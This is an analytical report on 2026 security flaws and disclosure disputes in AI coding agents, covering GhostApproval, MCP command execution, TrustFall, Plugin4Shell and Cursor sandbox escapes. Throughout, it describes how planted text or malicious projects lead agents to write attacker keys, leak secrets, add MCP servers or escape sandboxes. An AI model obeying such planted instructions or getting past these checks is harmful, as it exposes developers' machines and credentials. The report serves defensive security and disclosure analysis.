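Fendley and colleagues examined 112,568 workflows from projects active in the year to March 2026 and found 4,174 that they could hijack, or nearly 4%. They worked in private copies with made-up secrets, so the count measures unsafe workflow designs, and some of the real projects may have had little worth stealing. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub and found about 30,300 workflow files that mentioned Claude Code Action, 2,200 for Codex and 1,600 for Gemini. Most owners of those files probably had no reason to follow a security researcher's blog.

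A bulletin for Claude Code Security Review could have told owners that their projects were exposed if the tool ran on outsiders' pull requests with access to secrets. It could also have named the first version with the new block and warned that updating wasn't enough. Some workflows reference an action by a general label such as "v1", while others are pinned to an exact version until somebody edits the file. Owners of pinned workflows were the least likely to get the partial fix without knowing about it.

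The bulletin could then have recommended settings. Fendley and colleagues advise owners to let only authorised people start the agent, to give it only the keys and tools its task requires, and to restrict where it can send or post data. An agent that reviews security usually doesn't need permission to change the project. Requiring a maintainer's approval before each run also helps, but Isbarov and colleagues note that the protection ends once the maintainer approves. The maintainer may miss hidden text, or the attacker may edit a comment after the check and before the agent reads it.

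Owners also needed help finding out whether they had already been attacked. The keys could appear in the build log as well as in a comment, and Guan warns that an attacker could collect them from the log without leaving a trace in the pull request's conversation. An owner who checked only the conversation could wrongly conclude that no attack had happened. A bulletin could have included instructions to search old logs and pull request titles, and to replace every key the workflow could have reached. For Copilot, the equivalent check was to look for hidden text in issues already assigned to the agent.

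Owners can be unsure which version to install even when a flaw has a CVE number. NVD's record for the configuration-file flaw in Claude Code Action covers versions before 1.0.74, whereas Tenable lists 1.0.78 as the fixed version. According to The Hacker News, version 1.0.94 contains the fixes for the flaw that RyotaK reported. An owner who relied on NVD's record and updated only to 1.0.74 could still have been running an action with known weaknesses.

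## One symbolic-link flaw in six coding assistants

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, showed that six coding assistants could change a different file from the one named in the approval prompt: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Cursor, Windsurf, Augment and Google's Antigravity. AWS, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw. Augment and Cognition, which makes Windsurf, acknowledged the reports they received but had announced no fix. Anthropic rejected the one it received because the developer had trusted the project and approved the edit.

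SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes that Google owns Wiz, a cloud security company, so Wiz had an interest in one of the products it tested. The evidence consists of demonstrations, and ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no sign of exploitation in the wild.

### How an approved edit could leave the project

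A symbolic link, or symlink, is a file that points to another location. When a program opens the link, the operating system opens whatever the link points to. Developers use links to share one settings file between several projects, for example. A downloaded project can also contain a link to a file in the developer's home folder.

In Wiz's demonstration, a file that looked like the project's settings was really a link to a file outside the project. The project's instructions asked for a change to the settings. When the developer told the agent to set up the project, the agent followed those instructions and wrote the attacker's text into the outside file.

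One target was the list of keys that allow remote login to the developer's machine. Adding a key there helps an attacker only if the machine accepts remote logins, which many laptops don't. Another target was a start-up file whose commands run whenever the developer opens a terminal. Changing that file works even on a laptop that doesn't accept remote logins.

Programmers have known about this kind of mistake for decades, and it has its own class, CWE-61, in the catalogue of flaw types. The usual fix is for the program to check where a path really leads before deciding whether to allow a write. A harness can do this without the model's help.

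The tools differed in what they showed the developer. Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity asked for approval but showed the name of the link instead of the file it pointed to. Amazon Q and Windsurf wrote to the file before offering a way to undo the change, so an attacker's key could already be in place by then. Augment didn't ask for approval or offer a way to undo the change. It also followed a link to a file of fake AWS keys outside the project and displayed a key in the chat.

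Claude Code's prompt read, "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" According to Wiz, the model's reasoning had identified the file as a configuration file for zsh, a command-line shell. Wiz also attributes that sentence of reasoning to Augment's agent, so one attribution may be a mistake, but it separately quotes Claude Code's reasoning as recognising a link to Claude's settings file. The program therefore had information about the file that it didn't show to the user who had to approve the edit.

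Many users approve prompts without much thought, as Anthropic's figure of about 93% suggests, and an accurate prompt wouldn't help someone who never reads it. But even a developer who read this prompt in full would have approved the change, because nothing in it looked dangerous.

### Six vendors, six records

The table gives the position as far as it was public in early December 2026.

| Tool | Reported in 2026 | Vendor's reply | Fix | CVE number | Bulletin |
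|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 March | Acknowledged on 6 March | 27 May, language server 1.69.0 | CVE-2026-12958 | AWS bulletin, 23 June |
| Cursor | 27 February | Acknowledged on 2 March | 2 April, version 3.0 | CVE-2026-50549 | Advisory on Cursor's GitHub page |
| Google Antigravity | 26 February | Acknowledged the same day | 22 May | Pending on 8 July, none known since | None known |
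| Augment | 12 and 14 February | Acknowledged on 24 February | None known | None known | None known |
| Windsurf | 2 March | Acknowledged on 23 June | None known | None known | None known |
| Claude Code | 14 February | Rejected on 15 February | A symlink warning, which Anthropic dates to 5 February | None for this behaviour | None known |

Wiz lists Augment and Windsurf as "in progress". That is generous to Cognition, Windsurf's maker, which took 113 days to confirm receipt of the report and gave no further update before publication. Wiz published 128 days after reporting the flaw to Cognition and almost five months after its first report to Augment. Waiting longer would have left users of both tools unaware of a danger they could reduce by not opening unfamiliar projects.

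AWS was the most forthcoming. It is a CNA, and CIRCL's *CVE-2026-12958 (GCVE-0-2026-12958)* (2026) shows that AWS reserved the number and published the record on the same day. OSV's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) lists a severity of 8.5 out of 10. In its bulletin, AWS thanks Wiz, lists the affected versions of four plugins and says that no workaround exists.

The AWS bulletin still doesn't tell customers that Amazon Q wrote to the file before the developer could answer, or suggest that they check for login keys planted before the update.

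### Did the developer agree to the write?

In Wiz's test, the developer had accepted Claude Code's prompt to trust the folder and then approved the edit. Anthropic replied that the scenario "falls outside our current threat model".

The short reply omitted some arguments for this position. Once a developer trusts a project, an agent may run its tests and installation scripts, and an attacker who controls those scripts can often run code without a disguised link. Fixing the link would then leave easier attacks available. No tool can recognise every deception a project might contain. With a single decision at the start, developers at least know when to be careful, and anyone with doubts can open the project on an isolated machine.

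Other vendors have reasoned the same way. Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) described a related attack in May, in which the agent asks to copy a harmless-looking file and a link redirects the copy into the agent's own configuration. OpenAI closed the report about Codex CLI as a false positive, pointing out that the user approves the copy. Google also declined the report it received, arguing that users who download a malicious project and approve a command are attacking themselves. But Google fixed Antigravity's misleading prompt around the same time, so it didn't apply one rule to all its products.

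Wiz answered that consent requires accurate information. If the prompt names a settings file but the tool writes to the list of login keys, consent is "formally present but substantively empty". Wiz left open whether the tool or the developer should be responsible for spotting a malicious project, but observed that most of the vendors had treated the behaviour as a vulnerability.

The weak point in Anthropic's argument is the second approval. If trusting a folder meant agreeing to every write that its contents might cause, Claude Code wouldn't need to ask about individual edits. The prompt lets developers trust a project and still refuse a particular change. A cautious developer might refuse to run the project's scripts but allow an edit to its settings, and the link defeats that precaution. Projects also change after people trust them. A colleague could accept a stranger's contribution containing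 a link months after the team had answered the trust question.

The CVE definition includes violations of "an explicit or implicit security policy", so the result depends on each tool's policy. Antigravity had an explicit one. The security company Mindgard quotes Google's documentation as limiting the agent to the workspace (the open project) and the application's own folder, with access elsewhere off by default. Writing to the developer's login keys broke that policy, regardless of what the prompt displayed.

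AWS also treated the edge of the workspace as a security boundary. Its bulletin covers a second flaw, CVE-2026-12957, which let a project's configuration run commands automatically. AWS assigned this flaw a CVE number even though the attack worked only if the user had trusted the workspace.

The best evidence of Anthropic's policy for Claude Code comes from the flaws it did accept. NVD's *CVE-2025-59829 Detail* and GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) describe symbolic links that let Claude Code read files the user had explicitly denied it access to. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes a sandbox escape that required the user to download a malicious project, so a flaw can involve a malicious project and still fall within Anthropic's threat model. None of the three attacks depended on the user approving the forbidden access.

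The user's click therefore separates GhostApproval from the flaws that received CVE numbers. Anthropic's explicit position was that a click inside a trusted folder is sufficient approval, and a CNA may take that into account. But a prompt that names a file implies that only that file will change, since the name seems to have no other purpose. Wiz therefore has the better case under the part of the definition that covers implicit policy.

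### When did Claude Code start to warn about links?

Anthropic closed Wiz's report as "Informative" in February. Wiz later noticed that, by version 2.1.173, Claude Code resolved symbolic links and warned users before writing to sensitive files. Wiz asked whether its report had prompted the change, and Anthropic declined to comment.

On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic gave Wiz a different account. It said that it had added the symlink warning to the edit prompt in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report, as part of its own security work, and that the refusal to comment had been an automatic reply.

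This is hard to reconcile with Wiz's results. Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected, and Anthropic's changelog dates that version to 13 February, eight days after the warning supposedly shipped. The entry for 2.1.32 doesn't mention such a warning, although Anthropic has left security changes out of its release notes before.

A later entry suggests how both accounts could be true. On 19 February, version 2.1.49 changed path-safety prompts to give a reason "instead of a bare prompt with no context". Claude Code 2.1.42 may have detected some links but shown a prompt that looked like any other, or its warning may have covered only certain files. The public accounts don't establish what happened, and a test of version 2.1.42 by somebody outside both companies would be more useful than further argument about dates.

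If Anthropic's date is right, versions before 2.1.32 lacked the warning, and users received no notice when Anthropic added it. Anthropic's February reply, as Wiz quotes it, doesn't mention the warning. A sentence about it would have let Wiz retest within days instead of learning about it just before publication.

Callahan (2026) argues in *GhostApproval* that the early warning undermines Anthropic's defence because it suggests the company recognised the risk while publicly dismissing it. That doesn't follow, because vendors often add protection against attacks they don't promise to stop, and they would do so less readily if every improvement counted as an admission. The warning does show that an accurate prompt was practical.

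Anthropic kept working on the problem. Adversa AI tested copies made through the command line, which the harness handles differently from ordinary edits. Version 2.1.128 gave no warning when a file was copied into a project's configuration. Adversa AI credits version 2.1.129 with showing the real destination, but its detailed results are more mixed. For one project file, the new warning still showed the link instead. For a private login key, the sensitive folder appeared only in the option to allow access permanently, so someone choosing the plain "Yes" could easily miss it.

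On 2 June, Claude Code began asking for confirmation before writing to several start-up files, according to claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.160*. A setting added on 30 October makes the file-editing tools refuse any path outside the working folders, even in modes that skip prompts (Anthropic, 2026). On 9 November, Anthropic closed a gap that let a copy command avoid the usual path checks if it included the program's full path. These are substantial improvements, but users have to turn on the October setting themselves.

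### CVE-2026-39861 is a different flaw

Callahan also reports that Claude Code received CVE-2026-39861 for GhostApproval and that version 2.1.64 fixed it. The public records don't support this.

| | GhostApproval in Claude Code | CVE-2026-39861 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the link came from | The downloaded project | A command running inside the sandbox |
| What the user saw | A prompt that named the link | No prompt |
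| What failed | The description of the edit | The limit on writing outside the workspace |
| Who reported it | Wiz | A researcher called philts |
| Anthropic's response | Rejected | Fixed in 2.1.64, with an advisory |

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail*, Claude Code's sandbox let a command create a symbolic link to a location outside the workspace. Claude Code's main program, which runs outside the sandbox, could then write through the link without asking the user. Neither the sandboxed command nor the main program could have made the write alone. MITRE dates the record to 21 April, eleven weeks before Wiz published. Wiz's database entry, *CVE-2026-39861*, credits philts with reporting the flaw.

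The two flaws are easy to confuse because both involve a program that follows a link too readily, and version 2.1.42, which Wiz tested, is also in the affected range for CVE-2026-39861. A scanner would have flagged that version for an update. But a security team that marked GhostApproval as resolved because it had dealt with CVE-2026-39861 would have relied on a record that doesn't mention the misleading prompt.

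### Cursor's change of mind

A week before Wiz published, *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) described two flaws that Cato AI Labs had found in Cursor. Cursor ran the agent's commands in a sandbox by default, without asking, so developers wouldn't tire of approving them. Both flaws let planted text escape the sandbox after an innocent request from the developer. The text could arrive through a web search or a connected MCP server.

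One flaw, CVE-2026-50548, was that the sandbox allowed writes to whatever folder the agent chose to run a command in, even if that folder was outside the project. The other, CVE-2026-50549, was in how Cursor handled symbolic links. It checked where a link led before writing, but if the check failed, it treated the file as inside the project. An attacker could use either flaw to overwrite the program that enforced the sandbox, after which commands ran without restrictions.

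Ravia's team reported both flaws on 19 February. Cursor rejected the reports four days later because its threat model didn't cover misuse of MCP servers, even ordinary ones such as the server for Linear, a project-tracking service. The researchers contacted Cursor's security team directly on 26 February, and the team reopened both reports. Version 3.0, released on 2 April, fixed both flaws, which later received critical severity ratings.

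The flaws had not changed in those few days. The original reason was also a poor fit. It concerned how the attacker got in, but the same planted text could arrive through a web search, and the fault lay in a sandbox that was supposed to work even after the model had followed the wrong instructions. If the researchers had accepted the first answer, Cursor's users might have had neither a fix nor a CVE number.

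DuneSlide shows that "outside our threat model" can be the first reviewer's judgment, and that a second reviewer at the same company may disagree. It doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong about GhostApproval, because Cursor's users hadn't approved anything.

The official records were also slow to appear. Wiz dates Cursor's fix to 5 June, but according to Ravia, Cursor confirmed on 1 June that the link fix had already shipped in version 3.0. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) appeared on 25 June, twelve weeks after the release of 3.0.

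Wiz and Ravia each present CVE-2026-50549 as the number for their own finding. The record matches Ravia's finding more closely, because it describes an agent that creates a symbolic link and writes through it without approval, while the developer in Wiz's finding saw an edit and clicked "Accept". The two findings could share a cause, because the check failed when the target file didn't exist, and many developers have no list of login keys until somebody creates one. Still, nothing in the record shows that Cursor's approval screen had displayed the wrong path.

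That omission may have mattered to users of Cursor's separate command-line tool, who needed to know whether version 3.0 of the editor did anything to protect them. Adversa AI found that a version of the tool from 20 May 2026 gave no warning about symbolic links. Cursor closed the report as a duplicate of an earlier one on symlinks, but acknowledged that the new report described a different way to exploit the same flaw.

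### What a published threat model would need to contain

Anthropic and Cursor both gave researchers a reason that ordinary users had little chance of weighing in advance. A threat model can be a fair basis for declining a report if customers could have read it and adjusted how they worked. For a coding agent, it would need to be specific on several points:

- **Who the attacker might be.** The author of a downloaded project, an outsider who contributes to a trusted one, and someone who writes on a web page or in a connected service have different kinds of access. Cursor's first reply to Ravia excluded attacks through connected services, including reputable ones, and few customers would have guessed that.
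- **What trusting a folder permits.** Developers need to know whether a "yes" lets the project run commands, start other programs or redirect writes elsewhere on the disk, and whether it still applies after the files change.
- **What an approval prompt guarantees.** Wiz recommends that tools resolve links before displaying a prompt, warn clearly when a write would leave the workspace, and write nothing until the user has answered. A vendor that can't promise this for every kind of write, including shell copies, should list the exceptions.
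- **Which limits survive a mistaken approval.** Anthropic's numbered flaws suggest that deny rules and the sandbox are meant to hold inside a trusted project. If so, users can rely on them when they aren't sure about a prompt.
- **What happens when nobody is there to answer.** Adversa AI warns that build servers often trust their workspace and approve commands automatically, so an argument based on the user's consent has no user to apply to.

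The document would also need examples of reports the vendor has declined and any precautions customers can take. AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter on software security, suggests asking vendors whether they document such decisions where a buyer can see them before signing. A company that knows Claude Code's maker doesn't count disguised links as a vulnerability could scan new projects for links that lead outside the project folder, or open those projects only on machines without credentials.

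Finally, each version should be dated. Anthropic referred to its "current" threat model in February, and by November its tool had several new protections against links. Customers can't tell from those changes whether Anthropic now promises to stop such an attack or still offers the extra checks without a guarantee.

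## Flaws in a shared protocol and a shared plugin design

The six assistants in Wiz's study each had their own flaw in handling links, so each vendor could fix its own product. Other flaws come from something several vendors share, such as a protocol or a method of installing add-ons. The vendors may then disagree about whose flaw it is, and attackers can learn from one vendor's notice how to attack the others' users.

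### How a settings entry becomes a command

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created and maintains, is a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools. For example, a developer who wants an agent to search a company database can install an MCP server for that database, and any agent that supports MCP can then use it. Some MCP servers run on remote machines, while local servers run on the developer's own computer and have to be started by the harness before an agent can use them.

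The settings entry for a local server therefore contains a command. The harness runs the command and exchanges text with the new program through standard input and output (stdio). Anthropic's software development kits (SDKs), which developers use to add MCP to their products, run whatever command they receive. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after the command has run.

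In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this behaviour a critical vulnerability at the core of MCP. It becomes dangerous when someone other than the machine's owner can change the settings. OX found web applications that let users, sometimes without logging in, enter settings for a local server and so run commands on the application's own machines. OX ran commands this way on six live services. One was Letta AI, whose web page offered only remote servers but whose backend still accepted local ones.

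OX's estimates of scale, more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, are less useful because many of those downloads may have gone to developers who never let outsiders change the settings. Smimite writes in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* that the report is worth reading but that its technical finding is narrower than the headline suggests.

### What OX asked for

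OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. OX suggested two changes to the SDKs. One would let developers define the permitted commands in advance and restrict users to that list. The other would require developers who wanted to run arbitrary commands to switch on an option that marked this as dangerous.

Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour "expected". In the reply that flyingpenguin quotes, Anthropic described the behaviour as "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and the design as "a secure default". OX reports that Anthropic considers checking the input the developer's responsibility and did not object to publication.

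Two libraries, LangChain's MCP adapters and FastMCP, pass settings to the same mechanism. LangChain replied that application authors must check input from untrusted sources. FastMCP replied that it didn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability, because the MCP specification calls for starting a program. flyingpenguin also lists Google's Gemini CLI as a known issue with no CVE number or fix.

OX lists CVE numbers for ten products that use MCP, but none for MCP itself.

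| Product | Route of attack | CVE number | Status in OX's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | Web interface | CVE-2025-65720 | Reported |
| LiteLLM | Settings entered by a logged-in user | CVE-2026-30623 | Patched |
| Agent Zero | Web interface, no login | CVE-2026-30624 | Reported |
| Fay | Web interface, no login | CVE-2026-30618 | Reported |
| Bisheng | Logged-in user, with registration open to anyone | CVE-2026-33224 | Patched |
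| Langchain-Chatchat | Web interface, no login | CVE-2026-30617 | Reported |
| Jaaz | Web interface, no login | CVE-2026-33224 | Reported |
| Upsonic | A way past the list of permitted commands | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning |
| Windsurf | Planted text | CVE-2026-30615 | Reported |
| DocsGPT | An altered connection type | CVE-2026-26015 | Patched |

Bisheng and Jaaz have the same number, which is probably a copying mistake. The list also leaves out IBM's LangFlow, although OX could take over a LangFlow server without logging in and found more than 915 LangFlow servers on the open internet. LangFlow's maintainers took 66 days to acknowledge the report.

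Windsurf is the only code editor in the list with a CVE number. OX considers Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI vulnerable too, but found that only Windsurf could be attacked without user interaction. Planted text could make Windsurf's agent add a server to its own MCP settings, and the server's command then ran immediately. OX calls this attack "zero-click", but in its demonstration the victim first copied a prompt from the attacker's website.

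### Is there a safe way to start a local server?

If there is a safe way to use MCP, CVE rule 4.2.14 requires a separate CVE ID for each product that uses it unsafely. If there is no safe way, the rule requires a single CVE ID for MCP itself.

Three points support Anthropic's position. A developer can write the command into the program, where no outsider can change it. Someone who adds a server to a tool on their own laptop gains no new power, since they could already run commands there. Developers fixed the three patched products without any change to MCP.

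OX's best evidence comes from careful developers who knew about the risk but evidently still failed to prevent it. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, permitted only certain commands and removed special characters, but OX bypassed these checks in one step by using a permitted command. It found a similar bypass in Upsonic.

But both cases show only that filtering a stranger's command is unreliable, and a product with a fixed command has nothing to filter. OX itself advises developers to block outside input or let it select only from trusted commands configured in advance. Developers can use local servers safely this way, so OX's advice supports separate CVE numbers.

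The result would have been the same if a CNA had been unsure whether a safe way existed, because the CVE Program then recommends a separate number for each vulnerable implementation. In *Re*, a message in a CVE Board discussion, Pascal (2016) supported one number for a flawed specification and several for separately written products, "even if they happen to have made similar mistakes". Pascal also thought it would help if related records referred to each other. Such references could prompt a security team that looked up LiteLLM to check its other MCP products.

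The numbering rule doesn't settle whether Anthropic should improve its SDKs. When developers of ten products make much the same mistake, the SDK probably makes that mistake too easy. OX's "dangerous" option would have warned developers while they were writing the risky code, although existing programs that rely on arbitrary commands would have needed changes. OX also proposed building a list of permitted commands into the SDKs, but that is less convincing because OX itself got past Flowise's list. A prominent warning would also help, and Anthropic could add one without accepting that MCP has a vulnerability. LangChain and FastMCP would need to repeat the warning, because an application's author may never look at Anthropic's SDK.

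### TrustFall: what one click authorises

A downloaded project can also contain MCP settings. In May 2026, Adversa AI's *TrustFall* showed that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI all start a project's MCP servers as soon as the developer agrees to trust the folder. The project can approve its own servers in advance. All four tools preselect "yes", so the developer only has to press Enter. The servers then run outside any sandbox, with all the developer's permissions, before the model has done anything.

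Adversa tested only these four tools, so the absence of OpenAI's Codex CLI from its list is little evidence that Codex CLI is unaffected. *The TrustFall Vulnerability* (Vaughan, 2026) argues that it is not affected.

Since the fix for CVE-2025-59536, Claude Code has waited for the developer to answer the trust question before starting a project's servers. Adversa reported that the servers then started without another question. Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, on the grounds that a developer who trusts a folder consents to its full configuration. Adversa accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argues that developers don't know what they are agreeing to.

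The four tools ask for consent in different ways. Gemini CLI warns about the project's MCP servers and lists their names. Cursor CLI gives a warning but doesn't list the servers, while Claude Code and Copilot CLI ask only whether the user trusts the folder.

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's trust dialog warned that a project's MCP settings could run code, and it let developers trust the folder with the servers switched off. The newer dialog mentions only that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here", although an MCP server can also read login keys and other projects elsewhere on the disk. This makes Anthropic's argument that developers consent to the risk weaker than it was under the old dialog.

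Anthropic is also stricter with another setting. If a project tries to turn off Claude Code's permission prompts, the tool shows a second warning in red, with "No, exit" preselected. Anthropic told Adversa that the two settings operate on different surfaces and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence. That may be a reasonable way to organise the code, but a developer who has seen a red warning for one dangerous setting will probably assume that a project without a red warning has no dangerous settings.

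Better wording would help only to a point, because an attacker chooses the server's name, and one called "linter" would look harmless in Gemini CLI's list. Adversa recommends a separate question for each new server, with "no" preselected. It also recommends that the tools ignore any approval that comes from inside the project, which is stronger because people who open many projects may click through the separate questions as well. Developers could still approve servers in their own settings, which a downloaded project can't change.

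Automated builds have no user present to answer a trust question. Adversa found that Anthropic's GitHub action skipped the question and enabled a project's servers automatically. Tenable reported much the same behaviour in that action, and it was assigned CVE-2026-47751. The interactive version, in which a user must click to accept, did not receive a CVE.

Adversa's evidence is a proof of concept, but Datadog Security Labs' *Before The First Prompt* (2026) reports that attackers already use this kind of approach to reach victims. The attacks it describes begin with a request to download a project and open it in a coding agent, perhaps as a job-interview exercise.

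Adversa reported TrustFall to Anthropic and tested the other three tools only after Anthropic answered. It then published its findings without reporting them to each of the other tools' makers, arguing that a researcher can disclose a vulnerability to a vendor, "but not a convention". Serge Malenkovich of Adversa also told SecurityWeek that TrustFall was a convention shared by coding agents, not a Claude Code issue.

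This reasoning isn't fully convincing. Nobody maintains the convention, but Google, Cursor and GitHub each maintain a dialog that they could have changed before publication. Adversa also released a demonstration that works on all four tools. In favour of the reasoning, the tools were behaving as designed, and developers could protect themselves at once by changing their settings. Anthropic's refusal also gave Adversa some reason to expect the same answer elsewhere, although Cursor's reversal over DuneSlide shows that such guesses can be unreliable.

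### Plugin4Shell: a pinned version that nobody checked

A plugin is a package of add-ons for an agent, such as instructions, commands and MCP servers. Developers install plugins from marketplaces, which list where to download each one. Red Hat (2026) warned in August that plugins run with the user's full permissions and that, without version pinning, anyone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever its repository contains at that moment.

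Pinning is meant to prevent such surprises. A reviewer approves one version of the plugin's code, and the marketplace records that version's 40-character identifier. Agents should then install only that version.

AIR, a security company that sells its own plugin marketplace, published *Plugin4Shell* on 17 September 2026. The report showed how to defeat plugin version pinning in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report the approved version. The report describes the fix as a single line that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ (Constantin, 2026).

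AIR calls the attack zero-click because users who already have the plugin don't need to do anything. The attacker does need control of the repository, which a dishonest author has from the start and others can get by stealing a maintainer's account or taking over an abandoned project. This condition is realistic, since AIR's earlier research counted 925 add-ons whose repositories had been open to this kind of takeover or had changed hands, affecting 134,000 agents.

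Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September.

| Tool | Response | What users could read |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Nine release notes, none about the pin check |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | A changelog entry about verifying plugin checkouts |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No changelog entry about such a check |
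| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not fix it | Google had moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June |

None of the four had a CVE number or a security bulletin on 18 September, according to a Hacker News report that Digital Matters cites. Digital Matters looked later and also found none, so Anthropic's repair is a silent fix.

CVE numbers are much easier to justify here than in the MCP dispute. A pin is an explicit promise about which code will run, and GitHub's documentation described pinned installations of Copilot plugins as immune to later changes in the repository. The agents broke that promise, and no misleading approval prompt or debatable consent was involved. Anthropic and OpenAI now check the result, which shows that pinning can be used safely. Under rule 4.2.14, each vulnerable agent should therefore have its own number.

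Google's retirement of Gemini CLI doesn't change this. The CVE Program recommends assigning numbers to flaws in products that no longer receive fixes. If a record covers only such products, the CNA must tag it "unsupported-when-assigned". For people still using Gemini CLI, that tag would be more useful than the number of a fixed version, because they would learn from it that they need to switch tools.

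Only an update to the agent restores the guarantee, so the marketplaces couldn't fix the flaw for the vendors. The marketplaces could drop plugins hosted on services that allow the trick, but AIR points out that this would exclude services the agents officially support and wouldn't help with Gemini CLI, where the mistake took a different form.

### When one vendor's notice exposes another vendor's users

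If a flaw affects a single product, its vendor can publish once customers have a fix. Plugin4Shell affected several products, and a full explanation of Claude Code's fix on 16 June would have shown attackers how to replace plugins in Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI, none of which had a fix. Anthropic therefore had a good reason to stay silent in June, whether or not it was the actual reason. That reason no longer applied once AIR publicly explained the flaw on 17 September. A bulletin from Anthropic that day would have helped its own users without adding to anyone else's risk.

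OpenAI's changelog entry, "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts", gave Codex users more information than Anthropic had given theirs, but someone who understood it could guess that other agents lacked the same check and test them. When AIR published, the fixed version of Codex had been available for at least 36 days and Copilot still had no fix. Vendors that develop their code in public can't completely avoid giving such clues, but they can agree to release their fixes close together.

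AIR also couldn't wait for every vendor to fix the flaw, because it knew by 4 August that Google would never fix Gemini CLI, and waiting would have kept the flaw secret indefinitely. It published about three months after reporting the flaw. Copilot users were then exposed to a public technique with no fix, but they could act on the warning. Digital Matters advises companies to control who can add plugin sources and to check which repositories their pinned plugins come from. AIR might have reduced the risk by first warning that Copilot's pins were unreliable and publishing the method later, although a capable attacker could have worked it out from Codex's public fix.

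The same problem recurred that month. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws in seven coding agents, four of which had no fix at publication. Vendors also differ in how seriously they take a shared report. Cymulate's *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* describes one vendor that engaged thoroughly, another that paid a bounty but gave the repair low priority, and others that closed the report after little technical discussion.

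For a flaw in several products, a coordinator such as CERT/CC typically gives every affected vendor the same information, looks for vendors that the finder missed, and negotiates a shared publication date. It can then publish one notice that lists the status of each product, including those without a fix. It can't force a vendor to fix the flaw, and each additional party that knows about the flaw increases the chance of a leak.

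Digital Matters lists no coordinator in its timeline for Plugin4Shell. AIR reported the flaw to the four vendors itself. OX likewise says it handled its more than 30 MCP disclosures itself, working with individual projects.

With a coordinator, the vendors could have reserved CVE numbers in June and published all four records on 17 September. The CVE rules don't require that, but they recommend that CNAs work together on numbers when an unpublished flaw falls within the scope of several CNAs.

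Shared designs are becoming more formal, which may make coordination easier. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common specification for packaging plugins, on 6 August 2026. A mistake in the specification could affect several companies' tools at once, but a researcher who finds one would have a known group of companies to contact. Vaughan does not name Anthropic or Google, which make two of the four agents in Plugin4Shell, among the publishers.

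## An unpatched Cursor flaw made public

Disclosure can go wrong even when only one vendor has to prepare a fix, rather than four, as Mindgard's dispute with Cursor shows. On 14 July 2026, the security company published a flaw that it had reported to Cursor seven months earlier and believed was still unfixed. On Windows, opening a malicious project could make Cursor run an attacker's program with all the developer's permissions, without a warning or a request for approval. The attack didn't involve the model or prompt injection.

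Mindgard demonstrated the flaw with the Windows calculator, so the evidence was a proof of concept.

### Seven months of messages

The dates come from the timeline in Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | Mindgard emails its report to Cursor's security address |
| 18 December | Mindgard asks whether the report has arrived |
| 13 January 2026 | Mindgard asks on LinkedIn for a contact at Cursor |
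| 15 January | Cursor's head of security replies that an automatic invitation to its private HackerOne programme failed; Mindgard submits the report there |
| 16 January | The programme closes the report as "Informative" and out of scope; Mindgard objects, and HackerOne reproduces the flaw and reopens the report |
| 20 January | HackerOne confirms that Cursor has the report |
| 16 February to 1 April | Mindgard asks for news four times and gets no answer from Cursor |
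| 1 June | Mindgard tells HackerOne that it intends to publish |
| 14 July | Mindgard publishes |

HackerOne confirmed that the flaw was real and that Cursor had the details, but it couldn't make Cursor fix the flaw. On 1 April, HackerOne told Mindgard that it had no update either.

Cursor promises to acknowledge reports within five business days, according to The Hacker News (2026), but its first substantive reply to Mindgard took a month. Cursor did act on other researchers' reports. On 13 February, three days before Mindgard's first unanswered request for an update, it published an advisory with a CVE number for a sandbox escape reported by Novee Security. In the same month, it reopened Cato AI Labs' rejected sandbox reports within days.

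Mindgard's claim that nearly two hundred releases went by without a fix warrants caution. Its first post gives two figures, "more than 70" and "197+", and its last dated test was on 30 April, with version 3.2.16. By July the current version was 3.11, a much later release although the number looks lower. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, confirmed to The Hacker News that the company had tested nothing newer than 3.2.16. A quick retest before publication would have spared users a good deal of confusion.

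### Whose job is it to distrust a project?

Cursor explained the scope ruling in a 15 July forum post, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*. Under what it calls a shared responsibility model, customers decide which projects, prompts, MCP servers and tools to bring into their environment, and Cursor gives them controls to manage those choices. Its bug bounty generally excludes flaws that depend on malicious material already in that environment.

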